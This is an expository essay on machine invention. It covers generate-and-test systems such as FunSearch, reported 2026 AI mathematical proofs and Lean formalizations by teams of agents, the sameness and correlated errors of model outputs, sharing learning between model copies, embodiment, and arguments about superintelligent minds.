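In 2023, Google DeepMind used FunSearch on the cap set problem, which also arises in the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as color and shape, and each feature has three possible values, which makes 81 cards. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The cap set problem asks how many cards can lie on a table without any three of them forming a set. The answer for four features is 20. Nobody knows the answer for eight features, which make 6,561 cards. FunSearch looked for large collections of cards that contain no set.

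1. A person writes a program that builds a collection one card at a time and never adds a card that would complete a set. The person leaves one part open, the rule for deciding which card to try next.
2. FunSearch chooses earlier versions of the rule, favoring those with high scores, and shows them to a language model.
3. The model writes a new version.
4. The computer runs the program with the new rule and counts the cards in the resulting collection. This count is the score.
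5. FunSearch discards rules that fail to run properly, saves the others with their scores, and returns to step 2.

FunSearch keeps several populations of rules apart, so that an early success cannot take over the whole search. After about a million proposals, it had found a collection of 512 cards with eight features, while the largest that mathematicians had found was 496.

AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, can rewrite whole programs rather than a single rule. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

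The method works because the score lets the system keep partial progress. Suppose an improvement consists of five changes, and the model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding each one on a given attempt. Finding all five at once would take about ten billion attempts on average. If each change raises the score, the system can save them one by one and needs only about 500 attempts.

A search can't use partial gains to find an idea that brings no benefit until all its parts are in place, and changes to the rules of a field may often be ideas of this kind. When Copernicus's model of the planets appeared in 1543, it was not much more accurate than Ptolemy's. A search that kept only the models with the best predictions might have discarded it.

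Generate-and-test also needs a very reliable checker. If one proposal in a million is right and the checker wrongly accepts one bad proposal in a thousand, it will accept about a thousand bad proposals for every good one. That is why the method has done best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer almost perfectly.

### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant field, though mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. Few people had looked for a counterexample, and those who had were unlikely to try the model's approach, which required constructing a complicated high-dimensional shape with no sign that it would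 help. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman says that AI systems can keep going longer than mathematicians "in more treacherous waters" without being overwhelmed. If so, the model succeeded through concentration as well as imagination.

The Riemann hypothesis was a much bigger target. It dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

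ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, numbers with a real part and an imaginary part. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis puts every zero of the function on the line where the real part of *s* is 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected distribution.

In August 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the problem. According to Anthropic, Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. They proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line. Even reaching 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because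 there are infinitely many zeros and a vanishingly small share could still lie off the line. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that he saw "no pathway" from these methods to the hypothesis itself.

In October OpenAI published a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which the real parts of all the zeros are below some fixed number less than 1. The proof did not need the new concepts that mathematicians had long expected it to require, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

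### Who supplied the ideas for the Riemann proof

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis he found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, which describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov worked on a simpler relative of the hypothesis that limits how many solutions certain equations can have in finite number systems. His method constructs a polynomial that has a zero at every solution, with each of these zeros repeated *m* times. Since a polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, there can be at most *D*/*m* solutions.

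Differentiating a polynomial reveals its repeated zeros, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge thought of combining two approaches from a simplified version of the problem, and steered the work toward a setting where they might apply. This led to a chain of constructions called theta lifts, each of which imitates a repeated zero. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, which is the step Alpöge singles out as astonishing. For a sum over primes up to *X*, the length is √*X*, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

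Expertise seems to have mattered more here than in other recent results. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge also built on published work by others, and his timeline begins with a construction in one of those OpenAI results.

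So far, the proof looks like a very large new combination of existing mathematics. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, writes that mathematicians have not yet found any new kind of mathematics in it. Zador also used software to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered the most fields (12) and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields (29%). The comparison is only suggestive, because Zador is not a mathematician, the software sorted some of the proofs by file names alone, and a longer proof has more chances to touch many fields.

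The verdict could change, because nobody fully understands the proof. The outline in Alpöge's announcement makes no sense to experts, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, rests on thirteen statements that it does not prove. If an important new concept is hidden in one of them, mathematicians may not recognize it for some time.

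### A proof that experts can follow

Experts have already worked through the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, so it is easier to say what was new in it. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are a string of zeros and ones and whose result is a number between 0 and 1. An input's influence is roughly how much flipping it changes the result on average. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) explains what Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed in 2009. If the result varies substantially from one string to another, then some input must have an influence of at least 1/poly(*d*), where *d* is the polynomial's degree and poly(*d*) is a fixed polynomial in *d*.

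The average of a thousand inputs shows why this is plausible. No single input has much influence on the average, but the average also hardly varies, staying within five percentage points of one half for nearly all strings.

The conjecture matters because the probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, with a degree at most twice the number of times the computer reads its input. An ordinary computer can read the most influential input, then the most influential one remaining, and so on until the rest hardly affect the answer. A quantum computer therefore cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer reads than an ordinary computer. Aaronson says most experts already believed this.

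David Turturean found the proof with a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence and an unreleased Anthropic model. People chose the question and built the system, and Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) then explained the proof for other researchers in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, with help from Anthropic's public models. They divide the argument into four main steps and relate each to earlier work on similar functions and on combinatorics. For example, they compare one step with David Reimer's earlier "butterfly lemma". The proof contains new lemmas but seems to stay within an existing field, which fits Boden's description of exploration.

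OpenAI released solutions to two famous problems in optimization on November 24. Both concern linear programming, which finds the best outcome under constraints such as a budget or a limited supply of materials. The possible choices form a many-sided solid, and a best choice lies at one of its corners. One solution is a strongly polynomial algorithm, an efficient method whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges joins any two corners. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls these the two big open problems in the field. The disproof also means that the popular simplex method, which moves from corner to corner, can need a very large number of steps from some starting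 corners, even if it takes the best route.

AI has broken other records without a new method. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and number theorists look for solutions in which *x* and *y* are fractions or whole numbers. They can combine known solutions to build more, and a curve's rank is the number of independent solutions they need to build all the others, apart from a finite number of exceptions. The curve above has rank 1 because they can build every other solution from *x* = 3, *y* = 5. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. But they used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches took Elkies's technique further than people had, but they did not replace it or settle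 whether ranks have a limit.

### Research ideas that no computer can check

Most ideas in science and business can't be checked automatically, and the evidence that machines can invent ideas of this kind is weaker. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in language technology to write one research proposal each. They had an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. A third group consisted of AI proposals that Si had selected by hand. A model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style so that reviewers could not easily tell who had written them, and 79 experts scored them from 1 to 10.

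| Proposals | Novelty | Excitement | Feasibility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.84 | 4.55 | 6.61 | 4.68 |
| AI | 5.64 | 5.19 | 6.34 | 4.85 |
| AI, selected by a person | 5.81 | 5.46 | 6.44 | 5.34 |

The AI proposals scored clearly higher for novelty than the researchers' did. However, many of the researchers came up with theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked their proposals only in the top 43% of their own ideas. Reviewers may also have missed older work that the AI was repeating. In 2025 Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research proposals and papers. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased existing methods or borrowed heavily from them.

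Si and colleagues then tested how well the ideas worked in practice. They randomly assigned proposals to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about the results. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored the papers. Scores for the AI ideas fell much further from the proposal stage than scores for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. A proposal can sound original but depend on an impractical experiment or a method that does not work, and reviewers often discover this only when someone tries it.

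Models have improved a lot since 2024, so current ones might not do as badly. But in 2026, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. Machines seem better at producing ideas than at judging which are worth pursuing, unless a program can judge the ideas automatically.

### The same ideas again

Generate-and-test needs variety as well as quantity, and language models repeat themselves. Si and colleagues' system generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. A faster model would mostly have produced more duplicates.

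Different models also give similar answers. For the 2025 study *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and compared the answers of more than 70 models. In one example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver, while a thousand people would surely have given more varied answers.

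People who use AI for ideas can produce less varied work as a group. In a 2024 study, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had 293 people write very short stories, some with the option of seeing ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories of writers who could see up to five AI ideas as 8.1% more novel than those written without AI, but the stories written with AI were also more similar to one another.

Part of the sameness comes from training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer familiar ones. In 2025 Jiayi Zhang and colleagues found that changing the prompt could undo some of this. When they asked models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer, the variety of the creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The models could evidently produce more ideas than they usually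 did.

Designers can also use differences between copies, for example by giving each a different starting point, much as FunSearch separates its populations. It is easy to overlook how much variety people provide, because it comes from many people together. A machine that was better at invention than any individual might still have fewer distinct ideas than a large research community.

### The abstraction barrier

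Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible obstacle that they call the "abstraction barrier". Language models learn their concepts from human writing, so they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. If so, they could combine and explore human ideas faster than any person, but people would still have to make any changes to a field's rules.

Some machines don't face the barrier. AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, and it seems to have formed concepts that people lacked. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for these concepts in its neural network. They represented each one as a pattern in the network's internal numbers, and selected patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts. Afterward, all four were better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions that involved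 the same concepts.

Language models first learn from human text, but developers now also train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. This training can reward ways of thinking that are absent from the text. The question is whether it has produced new concepts yet.

The best candidate is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another of OpenAI's October results. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is extremely hard to find even a slightly better approximation than known methods give. Work on it relies on codes, which write down a solution redundantly so that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few places. Aaronson, in *Shtetl-Optimized*, reproduces messages giving the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" unlike the ones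 researchers normally use, and called it "alien craziness".

That is hard to reconcile with a strict barrier. But the strange new code is a new example of an existing concept, and Moshkovitz suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. Concepts such as the group or the limit became important because mathematicians could use them in many other problems. Nobody knows yet whether the new code will be useful elsewhere.

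The Riemann proof is a different kind of evidence. Many people had expected the hypothesis to need a deep new insight, and a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof around 2035, according to Mowshowitz. Zador reports that in March Terence Tao thought such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. The second now looks more accurate. If that holds up, a machine confined to human concepts can still solve problems that defeated people for more than 160 years, and being confined to those concepts would be less of a limit than it seems.

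A proof of 17 million lines also raises the possibility that machines will need fewer new concepts than people do. Zador argues that people feel they understand something when they can compress it into a theory small enough to run in their heads. Lawrence's argument about narrow channels also supports this possibility, since a machine that can handle a long proof has less reason to look for a short one. Mathematicians still want short proofs. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", and Tao as hoping that each result will eventually get its "right proof rather than its first proof". If people find such proofs with the help of AI, it may be hard to tell who formed the concepts in them.

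The lack of a clear conceptual revolution in 2026 is weak evidence for the barrier, because such revolutions are rare among people too. Suppose one important human result in a thousand introduces a concept that reshapes its field. If machines matched that rate, there would still be about a 69% chance of finding no such concept among 377 results.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a more direct test in which a model is trained only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be strong evidence against the barrier, but failure would be harder to interpret because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on.

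## Many copies, bodies and viewpoints

Much of the variety in human ideas comes from the number of people. Machines can multiply much faster. Most people need two or three decades before they can do productive work, and Sotala cites an estimate that raising a child to 18 in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000. Copying a machine costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up two terabytes, and a connection of 100 gigabits a second can transfer it in under three minutes.

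### What copying does that teaching cannot

A copy of an AI system starts with everything the original learned, including skills that nobody could explain. A human teacher can pass on only what they can explain or demonstrate, and every student has to learn it afresh. Genewein and colleagues point out that a copy also has the original's memories. For a language model in the middle of a task, these include the contents of the context window. Suppose an agent has spent an hour reading a company's accounts. The operator can save its context and start fifty agents from it, each looking for a different kind of fraud, whereas fifty human accountants would each have to read the accounts first.

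An operator can also stop a machine for any length of time and resume it later, which would be useful on a long space journey. Sotala describes a proposal by Carl Shulman for software copies of human brains. The operator would save a snapshot of a copy while it was rested and motivated, and restore that snapshot whenever the copy tired. Language models already work a little like this, because every conversation starts from the same parameters.

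Copies make experiments safer too. A designer could try different changes on thousands of copies, test them over a long period and keep only the ones that improved. Genewein and colleagues add that one copy could become a specialist through many lifetimes of simulated experience. Its owner could then run as many specialists as the work required and halt them when demand fell. Hardware would still limit their number. Sotala, drawing on the economist Robin Hanson, says that making new copies is profitable only until the next one would cost more to run than it earns.

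### Pooling what the copies learn

Copies stop being identical as soon as they have different experiences. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the copies' ability to merge what they learn gives them a great advantage over people. After leaving Google in 2023, he told the BBC that it was as if there were 10,000 people and "whenever one person learnt something, everybody automatically knew it".

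Hinton argues that the connection strengths in a brain suit that brain's own neurons and would be useless in anyone else's head. People therefore have to share knowledge through language, and he estimates that a sentence carries only about 100 bits. But digital computers can run the same parameters in exactly the same way, so copies of a network can share parameter changes directly.

1. Every copy starts with the same parameters and works on different data.
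2. Each copy calculates how to change every parameter to do better on its own data.
3. The copies exchange these proposed changes and average them.
4. Every copy makes the average change. They are now identical again, and the process repeats.

If three copies of a model calculate changes of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.2 to a parameter, they all add the average, 0.2. When the copies have equal amounts of data, this average is what a single copy would have calculated from all the data. Developers routinely train large models this way, which is one reason a model can learn from more text than anyone could read in thousands of years.

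If each copy has a trillion parameters, a full exchange involves 16 trillion bits, as many as 160 billion of Hinton's sentences. This comparison exaggerates the advantage, because an update can't contain more about the world than the data behind it. If a copy has read one page, its update contains at most what was on that page. The more important advantage is that copies can share skills that are hard to put into words, without having to work out what to tell one another.

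Averaging requires copies with the same design and similar parameters. Two networks that learned separately may do the same job with different parts. If one uses unit A to detect edges and unit B to detect colors, and the other does the reverse, their average may do neither well. But copies that start out identical can still be averaged after their parameters diverge slightly. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained language models on eight groups of processors, which made many updates on their own between exchanges. The models performed as well as with constant averaging, but the groups communicated 500 times less.

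A more serious limitation is that a model's parameters rarely change after release, so millions of copies of a chatbot don't learn from one another's conversations as they happen. Hinton's argument explains how models learn so much during training, but it will apply to copies in use only if researchers solve continual learning.

Copies can also swap files. In the passage AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronize their databases every hour, so that each knows what any of them has learned. They would need a common format, which Bostrom thinks the first software copies of human brains would lack. Language models can already share some skills as files. In 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA, a method that leaves a model's parameters unchanged and stores the results of new training in a small add-on. For GPT-3, this reduced the file for each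 new skill from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes. The add-on works in any copy of the same model but not in a model of a different design.

Files may also contain recordings of what other copies saw and did. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching is not always enough to learn how to act. Suppose recordings show an expert who knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that one. A machine that imitates the expert but doesn't know where the prize is has to pick a box at random. It may then treat its own choice as evidence that the prize is inside, because the box opened in the recordings always held the prize.

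Exchanging text is the slowest method but has the fewest requirements, since it works between any two systems that share a language. Sotala suggests that copies would misunderstand one another less than people do because their concepts are similar. Today's teams of AI agents rely mostly on text, along with shared files and databases.

### What teams of agents have done

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Wiles's proof takes 129 pages and leaves out steps that experts can fill in, but a proof in Lean has to include every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, and the agents produced about six billion tokens while writing it. At 69 tokens a second, the speed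 of Claude Fable 5.1, a single agent would have needed almost three years to produce that many.

The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. An agent could look up what was ready to work on without remembering the whole project. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who ran the project, occasionally told the agents what to do first, but the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

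The agents also caught one another's mistakes, although they all ran on the same model. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they found several that were false. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's reasoning, and the second agent checked the point and dropped its plan. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a lemma another agent had expected to take days depended on a theorem expected to take months.

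*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt with 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team, and used a third as many tokens. Running on a newer model also helped, as did the list Anthropic gave them of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof. Each agent wrote an average of only about 19 tokens a second, so the agents probably spent much of their time waiting for other programs or for work.

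A larger project followed in October. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, and the proof that the list of them is complete takes up roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 authors. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project drew on 715 papers and books. It exposed many small errors in the published arguments and 34 noteworthy problems that the team had to resolve. For the most substantial problem, the new proof takes a different route.

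These projects show that copies can divide up an enormous task, though a computer could check every piece and the main ideas already existed. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to do the same work on Fermat's Last Theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

Large teams have also made discoveries. In September 2026, 10,000 agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the result settled whether the equations can break down. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Willison, the agents took about 88 hours and wrote 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra, at its usual 54 tokens a second, would need 76 years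 to write that much. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, so they seem to have done most of their thinking separately.

How much a team gains from extra members depends on how much of its work can be done in parallel, as Amdahl's law implies. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes another project on finite simple groups, by a team in China and Britain. Running independent tasks at the same time made the work 4.2 times faster. The project's 30,298 statements form a network of dependencies 458 levels deep, so if every statement took equally long to prove, even an unlimited number of agents could finish only about 66 times as fast as one.

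How well agents work together also depends on the kind of work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that they cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result. They do worse as long-lived peers with different goals and no clear hierarchy. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a test in which a coordinated swarm found about as many software security flaws per token as agents working independently. Coordination helped more in an attack that the foundation also describes, where agents used methods that others had posted on a message board. Some might have failed without those methods.

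### How many opinions a million copies have

People often ask for a second opinion on questions whose answers no computer can check. This helps because the second person may not make the same mistake as the first, whereas an identical copy of a machine is more likely to repeat the original's mistake.

Suppose *n* judges estimate the height of a building and take the average of their estimates. Each judge's error has the same variance (the average of its square, if the errors average zero), and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The variance of the average's error is then

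variance × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The formula comes from squaring the sum of the *n* errors, taking the average, and dividing by *n*². The square contains *n* terms in which an error multiplies itself, each equal on average to the variance, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms in which one judge's error multiplies another's, each equal on average to *r* times the variance.

Extra judges reduce only the term containing *n*. When *r* is 0.5, a million copies halve the variance, as two independent judges would. If a single copy is typically wrong by 10 meters, the average of a million is still typically wrong by about 7. The table shows how many independent judges would be as accurate as a group of copies.

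| Number of copies | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

People are not independent judges either, since they attend similar schools and read the same news. But even different AI models share many of their mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, two models that picked wrong ones at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that models' mistakes become more alike as models improve.

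These percentages make an *r* near zero implausible, but they are not values of *r* and shouldn't be used in the formula. Copies of a single model probably share even more mistakes than different models do. The Gradient Institute warns that agents built on similar models may also reinforce one another's errors and create a false consensus.

Asking the same model repeatedly can still help, because some of its errors are random slips. Voting among the answers removes those slips but leaves the mistakes that the copies share. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had a Google model solve each of a set of school math problems many times and took its most common answer. Accuracy rose by 17.9 percentage points. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues gave a model up to 250 attempts at real programming problems. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt, and at least one attempt succeeded on 56% when it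 had 250. Automatic tests could identify the successful attempts. In other experiments, where the system had to choose an answer by voting, the gains leveled off after a few hundred attempts.

Varying the prompt is an easy way to try to get different viewpoints from a language model. Mingqian Zheng and colleagues assigned models 162 roles, such as a doctor or a mother, and asked them 2,410 factual questions. The roles did not improve accuracy overall. Different roles helped with different questions, and choosing the best one for each would have raised accuracy considerably, but the researchers found no reliable way to do so in advance.

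Discussion between copies doesn't necessarily help either. Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues reported in 2025 that simple voting accounted for most of the improvement that other researchers had credited to debate. In their mathematical model of debate, an agent is as likely to move away from the right answer as toward it.

Combining different models ought to lower the correlation between their errors, but it can also bring in weaker models. Suppose one model's error has a variance of 1 and another's has a variance of 3. Even if the errors are independent, the error of their simple average has a variance of (1 + 3)/4, or 1, no better than the first model alone. In 2025, Wenzhe Li and colleagues found that combining several answers from the best model worked better on a widely used test than combining answers from different models. A mixture did slightly better in some tests, so the choice depends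 on how good the models are and how much they differ.

Copies can add variety by looking at different things. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem could correct one another partly because each had worked on a different part of the proof and had different text in its context. A thousand copies in a thousand hospitals would see far more illnesses than one doctor could. But if their training had given them a false belief about medicine, they would all misread the evidence in the same way.

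### Whether understanding needs a body

Copies that look at different things in the physical world need sensors and often bodies. Some philosophers and scientists think a mind needs a body even to understand the world. Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human intelligence depends on skills that people learn by living in a body and that can't be reduced to rules. *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, treats thought as something an organism does through action rather than by processing symbols in its head.

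A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein suggests that action matters, at least for learning to see. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a kind of carousel. One kitten in each pair walked around and pulled the other, which sat in a small basket and saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to judge distances and to put out their paws before they reached a surface. The passive kittens didn't learn this in the carousel, but they recovered within days once they could move freely. This supports the idea that an animal has to connect what it sees with its own movements, though a robot can also make that connection.

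A stronger version of the objection is that understanding requires needs as well as movement. An animal has to find food and avoid injury to stay alive, so things in its surroundings matter to it. Nothing matters in this way to a program that can't starve or be hurt. On this view, a language model can use the word "hunger" correctly without understanding it. But this version of the objection would not rule out a machine that had needs of its own. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that would have to keep their own soft, vulnerable bodies in working order. They thought such robots might develop something like feelings.

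The strong version matters less if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals. A machine could organize famine relief well without having been hungry, as long as it could predict what hungry people need and do. People also learn a lot about experiences they can't have. Judy Kim and colleagues found in 2021 that people blind from birth understood much about color, such as why two bananas are likely to be the same color but two cars may not be. They probably learned this in large part from conversation.

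Words seem to leave some things out. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words on measures such as how strongly each word involved a certain emotion, sense or part of the body. The models came close to human ratings on abstract qualities, did worse on the senses, and did worst on bodily movement. Models that had learned from images as well as text were closer to people on visual qualities. This suggests that the gap comes from missing information, which sensors and robots could supply.

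Machines also need not be confined to one body. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an advanced AI could use many kinds of robots, including swarms spread over large distances. Robots already learn from one another. In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google had up to 14 robot arms practice picking up objects at the same time, and one neural network learned from their more than 800,000 attempts. In 2023 a group of 21 institutions pooled recordings from 22 types of robot. On several robots, a model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often than the methods developed by the robots' own laboratories. Data from one type of robot can therefore improve the performance of another.

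However, a single mind could not closely control bodies all over the world. A signal through optical fiber takes about a tenth of a second to reach the opposite side of the Earth and as long to return, which is too slow to steady a robot that has started to slip. Each robot would need a program nearby to handle quick reactions. A machine with many bodies would therefore be partly a team of copies, and it could pool their experience only by the methods that copies use.

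Robots can now do some real work. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, and in a trial a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive in a working factory, but at that rate the robot would fail once in every 25 attempts, and packing parts is a narrow job.

Another test used language models that no one had built specifically for robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis had several of them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A model with no body had evidently learned enough to control one much of the time, which is hard to explain if understanding physical tasks requires a lifetime in a body. The 39 failures could come from a poor grasp of movement, slow reactions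 or the way the test connected the model to the robot. A simulator leaves out much of what makes real robots difficult to control, such as worn motors and slippery floors.

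## Whether more capacity makes a different kind of mind

Most of the advantages described so far, such as faster reading and a longer search, are matters of degree. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, compares this to baking, where a better baker may make cakes faster, make more of them or make better ones. It is an open question whether enough speed and capacity would give a machine thoughts that no person could follow, or only more thoughts like ours.

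### The gap between apes and people

Bostrom begins his case for a difference in kind by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The human brain is only about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's, but humans alone have built a technological civilization. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom infers that small changes in a brain's size and wiring can have huge effects, and that the much larger changes possible in machines will probably have even greater ones.

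Bostrom argues in his book that speed and numbers do not explain the gap between human and animal minds. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people, ants live in large, well-ordered societies, and trainers have worked intensively with chimpanzees and dolphins. None of these animals has developed complex language, while small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have it. The difference must therefore come largely from specific features of the human brain. Congenital amusia, which leaves people unable to recognize simple tunes but otherwise able to think normally, also suggests that some abilities need their own circuits. Humans may therefore lack some talents because no human brain has the circuits for them. Bostrom thinks that a new ability as valuable as language would make us superintelligent.

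He expects such talents to matter most for problems that a large team cannot divide up and check piece by piece, because all the parts depend on one another. In his 2009 essay, Bostrom wrote that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more than processing power and memory, but are harder to predict.

The argument's weakness is that it rests on one jump. A change in the brain once opened up the vast range of abilities that separates people from apes, but that doesn't mean there are more such changes to come, because language may be a threshold that a species crosses only once.

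### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks there is only one threshold between kinds of mind and that people have already crossed it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes, he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

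Deutsch relies on the idea of a universal computer, which, given enough time and memory, can do any calculation that any other computer can do. It does this by following the other computer's program step by step, as a patient person could with pencil and paper. He explained the argument more fully to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *David Deutsch*.

1. The brain is a universal computer, so its hardware limits only its speed and memory.
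2. Technology can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
3. Special circuits make no difference. Suppose mathematical insight depends on one part of the brain and someone is born without it. That part only exchanges signals and chemicals with the rest, so a device that computed the same signals could replace it.
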